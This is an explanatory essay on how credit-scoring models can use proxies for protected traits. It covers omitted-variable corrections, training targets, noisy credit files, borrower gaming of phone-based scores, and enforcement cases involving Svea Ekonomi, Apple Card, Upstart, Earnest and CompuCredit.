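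Lenders and regulators also tend to look for proxies in the wrong variables. Gillis argues that ordinary loan variables identified Black borrowers more accurately than zip-code areas did, although zip codes are the standard example of a proxy for race. The comparison is shaky because the AUC figures printed with it are higher for zip-code areas (86%) than for the loan variables (79%). Even on those figures, a lender that deleted zip codes would keep most of its ability to identify Black borrowers.

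Gillis calls the underlying mistake the "input fallacy," the belief that a lender can make an algorithm non-discriminatory by controlling its inputs. She proposes that regulators instead examine the prices and decisions it produces.

Leaving a trait out can even create a gap between groups where none exists. Gillis gives the example of a lender that uses college attendance as a sign of ability, in a country where colleges discriminate against minority applicants. In an illustration with invented numbers, the majority and minority are the same size. Half of each group has high ability and defaults at 5%, and the other half has low ability and defaults at 15%, so both groups default at 10%. Everyone with high ability in the majority has a degree, but only half of those in the minority do. Nobody with low ability in either group has one.

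A model without group membership predicts a 5% default rate for people with a degree and 13% for people without one. Its average prediction is 9% for the majority and 11% for the minority, although both groups default at the same rate. Lacking a degree is a weaker sign of default in the minority, where 11.7% of people without one default, compared with 15% in the majority. A model that included group membership would account for this difference, and its average prediction would be 10% for both groups. In this example, removing group membership harms the disadvantaged group because the model then overstates its risk.

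### Flexibility and reconstruction in US mortgages

Machine learning makes it easier to reconstruct an excluded trait from other inputs, because it can combine them in ways that a simple weighted sum cannot. But it would change people's scores even if it reconstructed nothing, because it can fit the true relationship between permitted inputs and default more closely. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) use data on US mortgages to separate the two effects. They call the first triangulation and the second flexibility.

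A model that already has the borrower's race gains nothing by reconstructing it. So if machine learning still beats a traditional model when both have race, the improvement must come from flexibility. Fuster and colleagues use this comparison to separate flexibility from triangulation, and attribute 8% or less of the gain in accuracy to triangulation.

However, a flexible model can create a gap in predicted risk between groups even when no input is acting as a proxy. Suppose a third of borrowers have small debts, a third medium and a third large, and that the default rates for these sizes are 4%, 4% and 16% in every group. A straight line fitted to these rates predicts 2%, 8% and 14%. Now suppose everyone in one group has a medium debt, while the other group is split equally between small and large. The line gives both groups an average predicted risk of 8%. A flexible model predicts the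 true rates, which average 4% for the first group and 10% for the second, a gap of 6 points.

Something similar seems to happen in the mortgage data. Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch to machine learning. In their model of the mortgage market, the new technology slightly increased the number of people who could borrow and slightly narrowed the differences between groups in approval rates, but widened them in interest rates. They attribute the changes in interest rates mainly to the technology's flexibility.

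This is the best evidence against treating every disparity in a machine-learning model as a hidden proxy, but it doesn't settle the question for alternative data. Mortgage lenders have detailed information about income, debt and property, so race has comparatively little left to predict. A lender that knows only an applicant's phone and email address is closer to the lender in the phone example, where the missing trait matters more. Even a small share of the gain in accuracy can mean a large amount of money to the borrowers whose scores it raises.

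### Estimating with the trait, scoring without it

The omitted-variable formula also suggests a repair. If the trouble comes from leaving g out, a lender could put it in while estimating the weights and then ignore it when scoring applicants. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a correction of this kind. The lender first fits the model with both the ordinary inputs and the protected trait, so that the trait's effect lands on g and not on its proxies. It then scores every applicant as if g had its average value:

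score = constant + βx + γ · (average of g)

The last term is the same for everyone, so it affects the overall level of the scores but not the ranking. With the phone as the only input, β is 0, and every applicant scores 11%, the average default rate. This is the right result, because the lender never had a good reason to treat old-phone users differently. With the overdraft flag as the only input, the correction changes the scores only slightly, from 17.4% to 16.7% for people with the flag and from 7.7% to 8.1% for people without it.

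The difference matters most when the lender uses both inputs to set interest rates. Suppose the lender again needs an average return of 4%. Among applicants with no overdraft, the uncorrected model predicts a 6.7% risk for those with a newer phone, who pay 11.5%, and a 9.0% risk for those with an old phone, who pay 14.3%. After the correction, all of them have a predicted risk of 8.1% and pay 13.1%.

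Pope and Sydnor argue that the method removes proxy effects while keeping more accuracy than a ban on the contentious variables. Banning every input that correlates with the group would remove the overdraft flag along with the phone, leaving the lender with no way to distinguish its applicants.

The correction makes the model less accurate, though, because it deliberately discards the information that group membership carries about default risk. Applicants without an overdraft default at 6.2% in A and 10.0% in B, but the corrected model scores all of them at 8.1%, so group A in effect subsidises group B. Gillis points out that any effective ban on using a predictive trait has this result, which makes it harder to distinguish forbidding discrimination from requiring affirmative action.

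Removing proxy effects does not necessarily remove disparities. A lender that refuses applicants with an overdraft flag approves 54% of B and 78% of A with or without the correction. In the college example, the correction would widen the gap from 2 points to 2.1, because it removes proxy weight that happened to favour the minority. To remove the gap, that lender would need to interpret a degree differently for each group, which means using the trait when scoring people.

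The method also becomes harder to apply as models become more complex. A plain linear regression with enough data assigns the trait's effect to g, but many machine-learning methods shrink or spread out their weights to avoid fitting noise. If a hundred inputs already reveal the group, such a method may leave part of the trait's effect on those inputs. The lender also needs to know each past borrower's group. If it has to estimate race, wrong guesses leave some of race's effect on the other inputs.

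The legal objection to the correction is that it requires the lender to use the protected trait. Lawyers commonly assume that avoiding disparate treatment means keeping the trait out of the algorithm, and Gillis questions whether a lender may include it even to reduce disparities. Defenders of the correction can reply that its scores are blind in the usual sense, since two applicants who differ only in race receive the same score. But race has affected the weights, which affect what people pay. An applicant with a newer phone, whose interest rate rises from 11.5% to 13.1%, could argue that the lender's use of race caused the increase.

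Legal scholars disagree about whether models may use protected traits. Gillis notes that several now think discrimination law allows more use of them than the usual reading suggests. *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (Xiang, 2021) discusses omitted-variable bias as part of a technical case for allowing models to use protected traits or their proxies. A lender, however, has more legal risk to add than to remove by using race in training. Doing so invites a claim of disparate treatment, and it would mostly help to prevent claims of disparate impact, which federal credit rules stopped recognising in 2026.

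## When the training target is not what the lender should want

Pope and Sydnor's correction changes the weights on a model's inputs but not its training target. A model can use only permissible inputs, none of them weighted as a proxy for a prohibited one, and still make bad decisions because the lender trained it to predict the wrong thing.

### Copying past decisions

A lender that launches a new product has no repayment records for it, but it may have thousands of past decisions on similar applications, and it can train a model to predict those. The student lender Earnest began refinancing student loans in 2015 and making new ones in 2019. In a settlement with Earnest, titled *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that the company designed its model for new loans, in part or in whole, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Earnest denied the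 allegations.

According to the state, those earlier decisions depended heavily on individual judgment. The refinancing model was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen by hand. Until 2018, the underwriters who assessed applications could also override its recommendations on approval and price. Earnest gave them a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to balance them. An underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, even if the model's score meant a higher rate. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes.

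Suppose underwriters approve 60% of applicants with a prestigious job and 45% of those without one, although both groups default at 5%. A model trained on repayment would put no weight on the job, but one trained on the underwriters' decisions would, because the job predicts approval. If the lender then approves everyone whose predicted chance of approval is above 50%, it accepts every applicant with a prestigious job and nobody else.

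The model has removed the underwriters' inconsistency and turned their moderate preference into a strict rule. Testing it on other past decisions would not reveal this fault, because no model with only this input could match those decisions more often. The same risk arises whenever a model is trained to predict human judgments, as the reward models used to train chatbots often are.

### Repayment that nobody observes

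Training a model on repayment avoids copying underwriters' decisions, but a lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes. Relman Colfax noted in its 2022 report on Upstart that the training data covered only loans that Upstart had approved and applicants had accepted. As a result, a lender can discover that it approved someone who defaulted much more easily than that it rejected someone who would have repaid.

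Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 10%. Its model predicts a 6% default rate for graduates of North College, whose true rate is 14%, and a 14% rate for graduates of South College, whose true rate is 6%. The lender makes loans to North graduates, sees more of them default than predicted, and corrects the estimate when it retrains the model. It never learns that most South graduates would have repaid, because it makes no loans to them. After retraining, it may well refuse both groups.

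The second mistake doesn't show up in the model's measured accuracy either, because the test data also leave out refused applicants. Relman Colfax warns that past errors of this kind undermine both the current model and any less discriminatory alternative trained on the same records.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found two ways to learn about refused applicants in the US mortgage market. First, they followed the applicants' other debts. More than 90% of mortgage applicants had at least one loan product on their credit report, so the researchers could check who fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying. Second, they used the examinations in which US regulators assess how well banks serve their local communities. Banks lend more freely just before an examination, and the extra loans show how borderline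 applicants perform.

Refused applicants did default more often on their other debts, so the refusals were not arbitrary. But the higher average doesn't show which individuals the lenders misjudged. To find out, a lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, accepting some losses to get the missing records. The South American phone company came close to doing this when it gave credit to customers with bad credit records or none.

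### Profit as the target

Upstart's model predicts both early repayment and default, and combines the two into an estimate of the cash a loan will bring in. Someone who repays early is a good credit risk but stops paying interest, so the investor earns less.

Suppose a $1,000 loan costs $60 to set up and earns $80 a year after funding costs. One borrower is certain to repay after a year, which leaves a profit of $20. Another will keep the loan for three years and then has a 10% chance of defaulting, which would cost the lender $500. The expected profit is $240 − $60 − $50 = $130. A model trained to predict default ranks the early repayer higher, while a model trained to predict profit ranks the riskier borrower higher.

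This may be fair, because a lender that ignored early repayment might have to charge everyone more to cover its cost, including people who keep their loans to the end. Whether it harms a protected group depends on who repays early. If early repayers are mostly people with savings or better offers elsewhere, a profit target would favour people who have neither.

Relman Colfax thinks that accurately predicting default and early repayment would probably count as a legitimate business interest, but says the scope of such interests is unsettled. In its search for a less discriminatory model, the firm looked only at disparities in predicted default, so the search would not have been aimed at a disparity that came from predictions of early repayment.

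Fees can pull the target further from the borrower's ability to pay. Blattner and Nelson use a general formula for a mortgage lender's profit on a loan:

profit = α + βR − γδ − c

The lender breaks even when δ = (α + βR − c) / γ, where δ is the probability of default, α is revenue other than interest, βR is the interest the lender keeps, c covers other costs, and γ is the lender's loss if the borrower defaults. With $60 of interest, $20 of costs, a loss of $500 on default and no fees, the lender can accept a default risk of up to 8%. Adding a $40 fee raises the limit to 16%, although borrowers are no more able to repay.

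Late fees could make this worse, because the lender would earn more from borrowers who struggle. A model trained on total revenue might then rank someone who often pays late but always pays eventually above someone who pays on time. The formula shows why a lender might benefit from such a model, but it isn't evidence that any lender has built one.

### Noise in the credit file

Default is harder to predict for some people. Blattner and Nelson tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score, on mortgage applicants. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

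A noisy score can turn a safe applicant into a refusal. In Blattner and Nelson's model, a lender combines what an applicant's file suggests with the average for the applicant's group, and relies less on the file when it is noisier:

estimate = w × (what the file suggests) + (1 − w) × (group average)

The researchers apply this to a transformed measure of risk, but plain percentages show the effect. Suppose the group's average risk is 10%, the applicant's file suggests 4%, and the lender refuses anyone above 7%. If the file is informative, w might be 0.8, so the estimate is 5.2% and the lender approves. If the file is noisy, w might be 0.4, so the estimate is 7.6% and the lender refuses.

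The modelling could have caused the gap, since credit scorers must use one formula for everyone and have fewer minority borrowers to learn from. Blattner and Nelson tested this by building their own models from up to 219 credit-file variables and about 365,000 applicants. They fitted a separate model for each group, and in another test gave the groups equal weight in training. Neither approach changed the gap much. Giving the model the protected trait would therefore do little here, although it would have helped the minority graduates in Gillis's college example.

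The main problem was what the files contained. The score had an AUC of 72% for people with one or two accounts and 85% for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. They were also more likely to have a past default, which makes later defaults harder to predict. Differences like these explained 46% to 53% of the accuracy gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no past default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict, but their evidence is tentative.

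They also simulated a mortgage market in which minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's. Minority approvals rose by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of that increase came from lenders no longer refusing creditworthy applicants. For low-income applicants, the same change raised approvals by only 0.8 points, partly because better information also led lenders to reject bad risks they had been approving. The paper's headline figure of about half therefore applies to minority applicants, not low-income ones. These are all model estimates rather than results observed at a lender.

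Noise and missing outcomes reinforce each other. Refused applicants' files stay thin, so their next score is noisy too. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis" and conclude that better scoring methods alone may not break the cycle. Rent payments or phone records could fill some of the gaps, but people can change their phone use much more easily than their loan history.

### Once borrowers know what counts

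The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, which is now called Goodhart's law. In lending, a model learns how phone use relates to repayment from people who had no reason to change their phone use, but borrowers do have a reason to change it once loans depend on it.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, repeat a news report about a scammer who spent months studying a digital lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), they write that several lenders restricted lending after such manipulation.

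To measure the problem, Björkegren and colleagues gave 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya an app that recorded how they used their phones. Financial rules prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them. Average weekly payments were about the size of a typical Kenyan digital loan.

In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, so the researchers could observe their normal behaviour. In others, the app rewarded a single behaviour, for example with 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used this to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. They assumed that changing a behaviour by d units costs a person ½cd², where c is higher for harder changes. If the app pays b per unit, the person gains most by changing the behaviour by b/c units. The researchers estimated that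 a reward of one cent per action would produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls.

Gaming does damage because people differ in how easily they can change their behaviour. If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the lender could subtract them. The researchers estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. People who described themselves as good with technology had a small advantage. A high score may therefore reflect skill at gaming the model as well as the trait the model is meant to predict.

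### Training a model to expect manipulation

The researchers then compared two ways to train a model. For a single behaviour x and a correct payment y, the standard method chooses a constant a and a weight b to minimise the average of

(y − a − bx)²

The manipulation-aware method also takes into account how people will respond to the weight:

(y − a − b(x + b/c))²

Raising b now has a drawback, because it leads people to change x, and they change it more when c is low. In the rule for predicting income, the standard model added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The manipulation-aware model still added 0.54 cents for each outgoing call but deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It also replaced texts received with texts sent or received in the evening, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

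In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted that they were, for example, high earners. Some participants also saw the exact rule and a calculator for working out their payment. The table gives the typical error in dollars across all the traits tested, which is the root mean squared difference between the payments people received under the model and the payments they should have received.

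| Situation | Standard model | Manipulation-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward, rule kept secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The standard model was slightly more accurate than the manipulation-aware model when nobody had a reason to game it, but clearly less accurate once people knew the rule. Disclosing the rule increased the standard model's error by 23%. Switching to the manipulation-aware model at the same time limited the increase to 9.3%. When all the traits are combined, the difference between the two models under disclosure is unlikely to be due to chance, but for income alone it could be.

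Secrecy protected the standard model in the short run, because participants who didn't know the rule often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But the scammer with 30 SIM cards shows that determined people can work out a secret rule. Secrecy also conflicts with telling applicants why a lender refused them.

Retraining on recent data doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In one of the researchers' simulations, the model learned to ignore a behaviour that people had been gaming. People then stopped gaming it, so it became predictive again and the next version relied on it again. Lenders can also drop inputs that are easy to game, but *Strategic Feature Selection* notes that it is not well understood when this improves predictions. Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, offer theoretical support for keeping such data but committing to rely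 on them less than their past accuracy would suggest, because data become less informative the more a decision depends on them.

The Kenyan experiment shows that people will game a simple rule for modest incentives, but it is weaker evidence about how much gaming would cost a lender. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. Participants also never had to repay what they received, so the experiment did not measure repayment, which is what a lender would be predicting.

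### A bad target or a bad correlate

A lender can distinguish a bad target from a bad correlate by imagining that the model predicts its target perfectly. A model trained on underwriters' decisions would then reproduce all their favouritism, and a model trained on late fees would find every borrower who pays late. Better data would make these models worse, so the lender needs to change the target, for example from past approvals to repayment.

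If the target is default, perfect prediction would be much closer to what the lender should want. The old phone in the earlier example, a thin credit file and a text count that applicants have manipulated all make default harder to predict, and changing the target would not solve these problems. The lender needs to measure savings directly, collect better records, or put less weight on behaviour that is easy to change. It also needs to know whether refused applicants would have repaid, which it has never observed.

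An out-of-time test can help detect gaming, because a correlate that people have learned to exploit should predict less well in later data. It would not detect a model that merely imitates the underwriters if the later data also consisted of their decisions. For that, the lender would have to compare the model's scores with actual repayment, including repayment by some people the underwriters would have refused.

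Some correlates still predict repayment after borrowers learn about them. A borrower who starts paying rent on time to improve a score has also become better at paying bills, whereas one who sends fewer texts for the same reason has not. Björkegren and colleagues note in the 2023 version of their paper that using only inputs that affect the outcome can encourage such useful changes, but may make predictions less accurate.

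Even a perfect prediction of default would not show whether borrowers can afford their loans. To train a model to predict affordability, a lender would have to record hardship as well as missed payments.

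## How complaints, test applications and investigations exposed proxies

A refused applicant sees only their own decision. Finding out whether a lender's model relies on a proxy requires comparing that decision with other people's, applying again with one fact changed, or obtaining the lender's records. Customers, campaigners and regulators have tried all three methods since 2008. Most of the questionable inputs they found were ones that people had chosen, and clear cases of a proxy that a model learned in training are hard to find.

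### A refused purchase in Finland

In July 2015, a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, but the lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused him. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch describes the case in *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. When the man asked why, the company first said it did not have to give a reason, then said it had relied on a statistical score from an outside service. He complained to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, whose office investigated for more than a year.

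The man had no missed payments on record, and Svea Ekonomi had not asked about his income. His score was based on facts such as his age, sex, first language and place of residence. The scoring service gave fewer points to members of groups in which poor credit records were more common. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish.

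Sex, age and language were direct inputs here, so no model had to reconstruct a protected trait. The company used them as proxies for finances it had not looked at. The problem was obvious once the ombudsman knew how the points worked.

In March 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ordered the company to stop and threatened it with a €100,000 fine. The tribunal accepted that a lender may assess creditworthiness, but held that this means looking at the individual's own income, assets and credit history. It objected to a decision based solely on how other people with similar characteristics had behaved. If extended, that objection would apply to any credit score, since all of them predict one person's behaviour from other people's. It is easier to defend the tribunal's narrower point that the company had offered no evidence that an area's average revealed anything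 about one resident's ability to pay.

A single complaint can expose a practice without showing how common it is. Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, reports the ombudsman's comment that other creditors appeared to use similar scoring. A second complaint about Svea Ekonomi revealed a different fault. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website, describes an upper age limit that the company applied without considering applicants' finances. Regulators are still asked about such inputs. Estonia's equality commissioner was asked whether lenders may use sex to assess credit risk and responded with an opinion, *Soo kui demograafilise tunnuse kasutamise lubatavus krediidiriski hindamisel* (2026).

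### Spouses with different credit limits

Unlike the Finnish man, who had to ask for an explanation before he could suspect anything, married couples who applied for the Apple Card could compare their offers. On 7 November 2019, three months after the card's launch, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders described a similar gap. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the lending decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

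The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the complaints and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants and obtained data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch and the start of the complaints. Using regression analysis, which estimates how outcomes differ between groups after adjusting for other factors, it found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also found no policy of judging women and men by different standards.

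The regulator asked the bank to explain its decision for each person who had complained to the regulator about discrimination. The bank's reasons included credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one partner was named on the mortgage. The card also did not allow authorised users, people who may spend on someone else's account. A spouse who would normally have been added to a partner's card therefore had to apply alone.

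This is good evidence against the original accusation, that the bank treated equally creditworthy women worse than men. It is weaker evidence that the inputs did women no harm, because adjusting for credit characteristics removes any difference that comes through them. Suppose a bank offers a $10,000 limit to people whose name is on a mortgage and $4,000 to everyone else. Among 100 couples with a mortgage, 60 have it in both names, 30 in the husband's only and 10 in the wife's only. The average limit is $9,400 for the husbands and $8,200 for the wives, but a regression that adjusts for whose name is on the mortgage would find no difference between men and women.

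Whether the $1,200 gap is a problem depends on whether being named on a mortgage predicts repayment. The New York State Department of Financial Services did not publish its regression's numerical results or describe any search for a less discriminatory alternative. It did acknowledge that lawful credit scoring can reflect and perpetuate inequality.

The people who complained were also unusual in that almost all had previously found credit easy to get, so the bank's decision surprised them. Someone used to refusals might not have thought another one worth reporting. The law required the bank to explain only refusals, so customers who got a card with a low limit had no right to an explanation. The regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the bank for this lack of transparency.

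The investigation also covered a short trial of alternative data. After the launch, Goldman Sachs let some applicants with little or no credit history share their record of buying Apple devices and the payment methods they had on file with Apple. It offered approved applicants a credit limit of up to $2,500. The regulator found no violation in this trial. The bank ended it because the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

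### The same borrower at different schools

Comparing spouses is difficult mainly because they have different credit records. Test applications avoid this problem. The Student Borrower Protection Center, a nonprofit that campaigns on student debt, used them to examine Upstart, whose model considered where applicants had studied. For *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Center invented a borrower and changed only his school.

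KPBS's *Graduates Of Historically Black Colleges May Be Paying More For Loans* (2020) describes how the Center submitted dozens of applications in the name of a 24-year-old financial analyst in New York who earned $50,000 a year. The Center found that, for a five-year loan of $30,000, he would pay $3,499 more in interest and fees, or roughly $58 a month, if he had attended Howard University than if he had attended New York University (NYU). A graduate of New Mexico State University, which has many Hispanic students, would pay at least $1,724 more than the NYU graduate.

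About 90% of Howard's students are Black, compared with 6% of NYU's, according to a statement by the Student Borrower Protection Center (2020) and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF), a civil-rights law organisation.

Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, told the radio network NPR that "hypothetical, contrived applicants" were anecdotal and did not reflect the real world. He said that Upstart had tested its model for bias on millions of applicants. But because the test applicants were invented, they could be made identical except for their school, so the school must have affected the price. Data on real applicants rarely allow such a clean comparison.

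Girouard's objection is stronger against wider conclusions, because one young analyst's offers can't show how many real borrowers paid more, or whether Black applicants as a whole did worse. Upstart also pointed to the figures it had given the CFPB, and said the gains held in every racial group it had tested. Those figures don't rebut the Center's criticism either, because a model can improve on its predecessor for every group while a Howard graduate still pays more than an NYU graduate with the same salary.

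The price gap also doesn't prove that the school was a close proxy for race, because a school may also predict repayment through its graduates' earnings. At the time, Upstart grouped schools by incoming students' average scores on the SAT and ACT, the standard American admissions tests. A tester could have submitted the same application with a mostly white college whose average score matched Howard's. If that application had received the same offer as the Howard one, the higher price would have followed test scores rather than racial make-up.

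Even that result would not have ruled out the input as a proxy for race. A review published by Senator Warren's office notes that minority students are disproportionately concentrated in schools with lower average scores. To test whether the scores predicted repayment mainly through race, an investigator would need repayment records and an estimate of each borrower's race, which outsiders cannot get by submitting test applications.

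The Center also compared student loans from Wells Fargo, but with a less precise method. It used the midpoints of the bank's published rate ranges for two products, not offers to an individual. Students at four-year colleges would pay 8.22% and those at community colleges 10.87%, a difference of $1,134 over the life of a $10,000 loan. At the top of each range, the four-year student would pay slightly more in total, $24,335 against $24,200, over a repayment term three years longer. The comparison shows that the bank priced two openly separate products differently, but it cannot show whether a model used a proxy.

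Concern about the use of schools in lending dates back to at least 2007. An inquiry by New York's Attorney General that year found that one large lender's interest rates varied by up to 6% with the borrower's school, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center. A small organisation's ability to find such an effect from outside, through a lender's own website, was new in 2020.

### From test applications to an outside monitor

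The Center's study prompted senators to write to Upstart within days of its publication in February 2020. In July, the Center and LDF sent a letter alleging that the algorithm probably broke fair-lending law. By August, Upstart had told the two organisations that it was changing how it used education data. According to Relman Colfax, the company stopped grouping schools by average test scores and grouped them by graduates' average income instead.

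Upstart also adjusted graduates' incomes for what it called minority-serving institutions, which it defined as schools where at least 80% of students belonged to the same racial group. It compared each school's graduate incomes with the average for its category. Suppose graduates of minority-serving institutions earn $50,000 on average and graduates of other schools earn $60,000. A minority-serving school whose graduates earn $55,000 is 10% above its category's average, so the model treats it like a school in the other category whose graduates earn $66,000. Howard, where about 90% of students are Black, would meet this definition, but a school where 60% of students were Hispanic would not.

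On 1 December 2020, Upstart, LDF and the Center announced an agreement to review the model together, according to LDF and Student Borrower Protection Center (2020). They appointed Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, with access to the model and its data. Relman Colfax brought in specialists in machine learning and in the statistics of discrimination, and published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

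The monitor, Relman Colfax, found no input that appeared to be a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. But it found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate. It also found some differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, all too small to meet its threshold for further review. The firm says it often finds a significant gap for at least one group in other lenders' models.

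These results neither confirm nor refute the test applications. Upstart had changed its use of education data before the monitor began testing, so the monitor examined a different model from the one that produced the higher price for Howard. Relman Colfax took no position on the Center's study. The two methods also measured different outcomes. The Center compared prices for an applicant who kept getting offers, so it could not have found a gap in approvals. Finding one would require data on many real applicants.

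Upstart nonetheless treated the outcome as a vindication. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024) quotes a company representative as saying the monitor had confirmed that the model did not "include variables that implicate race, national origin, sex, or age". That claim goes further than the evidence, because the monitor tested inputs one at a time and warned that it could not rule out proxies formed when the model combined them. The monitor also identified an alternative model that would probably have approved more Black applicants, but it and Upstart never agreed on how much loss of accuracy would be acceptable.

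### What lenders' own records revealed

The monitor needed Upstart's cooperation. Government agencies can investigate unwilling lenders and find practices that no customer knows to complain about. But they look for violations of particular laws, which affects the questions they ask.

The card company CompuCredit advertised credit limits of "up to" $3,250 and encouraged customers to use the card wherever they liked. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008), it then cut customers' limits using a scoring model that penalised spending on marriage counselling, therapy and tyre repairs, and at pawnshops, bars, billiard halls and massage parlours. The model also penalised cash advances, which the company's own letters had promoted. In some cases, the company reduced a customer's limit to less than they already owed and then charged them a fee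 for exceeding it, so the model's prediction of financial trouble could help cause it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused CompuCredit of deceiving customers by failing to tell them about the model. It did not allege discrimination, so it did not need to establish whether any of the purchases the model penalized stood in for a protected trait. Marriage counselling is an obvious candidate, since most people who pay for it are married and marital status is protected. The complaint also does not explain how the penalties were set. They may have been based on data about past customers or on someone's opinion of people who, for example, visit pawnshops.

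CompuCredit settled without admitting a violation. The FTC (2008) estimated that customers would receive more than $114 million in credits, but this sum does not measure the harm done by the scoring model, because the credits came from reversing fees and most of the complaint concerned misleading offers. The settlement's main terms required clearer disclosure of limits on available credit and did not ban behavioural scoring. A company that had explained its penalties prominently could have answered this particular charge.

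The Massachusetts Attorney General investigated the student loan lender Earnest for discrimination and announced a settlement on 10 July 2025 (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest paid $2.5 million and denied the allegations, which no court has tested because the case settled.

Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans included the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's average rate of loan defaults at each college, in every applicant's score. Graduates could therefore lose points because other people from their college had defaulted, whatever their own record. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in both approvals and loan terms.

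Earnest set the weights in its scorecard by hand, so this was not a case of an algorithm discovering a proxy for race. That could have let the fault persist. If applicants' income and debts already accounted for all the extra risk at a high-default college, a model fitted to repayment records would give the college almost no weight, but a hand-weighted scorecard would keep deducting the same points until somebody checked.

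The state alleged that Earnest never checked its models for disparate impact. Company policy required that the compliance officer receive a written certification that each new lending criterion was lawful, but the officer never received one. The case is therefore evidence of an untested proxy, but it does not establish how much of the default rate's predictive value, if it had any, came from race.

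Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card (US permanent residence). It did this early in the application, before assessing whether they could repay. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that the rule created a risk of discrimination by national origin, in breach of federal and state law. Federal agencies reversed their position on immigration status in January 2026, which may make the federal part of a similar claim harder to bring.

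Complaints would probably not have uncovered the use of college default rates. Employees who refused an application had to select reasons from a menu that did not always include the educational inputs, so a graduate who had lost points for their college might have received a different explanation. The investigators had access to the model's history and to internal messages in which underwriters discussed one another's biases and worried about misapplied adjustments. But this access came late, and Earnest had stopped using the default rate in that model almost eight years before the settlement.

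### Chosen proxies, learned proxies and a false alarm

A proxy can enter a model because someone selects it or because training gives it weight. The public evidence supports classifying these cases as follows.

| Case | Disputed input | How it came to matter | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompuCredit | Type of merchant | Unclear | Undisclosed, and untested as a proxy for a protected trait |
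| Svea Ekonomi | Sex, age, language, residence | Points based on group averages | Chosen |
| Apple Card | Sex | No sign that the bank used it | False alarm about unequal treatment |
| Upstart before August 2020 | School, grouped by test scores | People chose the grouping for a machine-learning model | Partly chosen, possibly partly learned |
| Earnest, until 2017 | College's default rate | People chose the input and its weight | Chosen |
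| Earnest, until 2023 | No green card | Fixed rule | Chosen |

The Upstart case comes closest to a learned proxy. People decided to group schools by test scores, but a machine-learning model used those groups to predict repayment. Nobody has published a test of whether, in the version the Center examined, the groups improved the model's predictions mainly by tracking race.

The table lists few learned proxies, but this is weak evidence that they are rare in practice. Complaints and test applications work best for familiar inputs. A borrower can suspect that a lender penalizes their college or language, and a tester can submit an application with a different one. Neither can easily suspect a combination of 25 harmless-looking facts. Girouard told NPR that Upstart's model examined more than 1,000 factors, and the Center's test varied one of them.

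## Testing whether an input stands in for a protected trait

An auditor with access to a lender's records can test every input, including ones that no borrower would think to question. But the auditor must first know which borrowers belong to the protected group, and US lenders generally may not ask about race except on mortgage applications. Auditors therefore estimate race, and errors in their estimates affect every later test.

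### Estimating race from a name and an address

The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname with data on where members of each race live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, set out the calculation. For each group, the auditor multiplies two numbers:

(share of people with this surname who belong to the group) × (share of the whole group that lives in this area)

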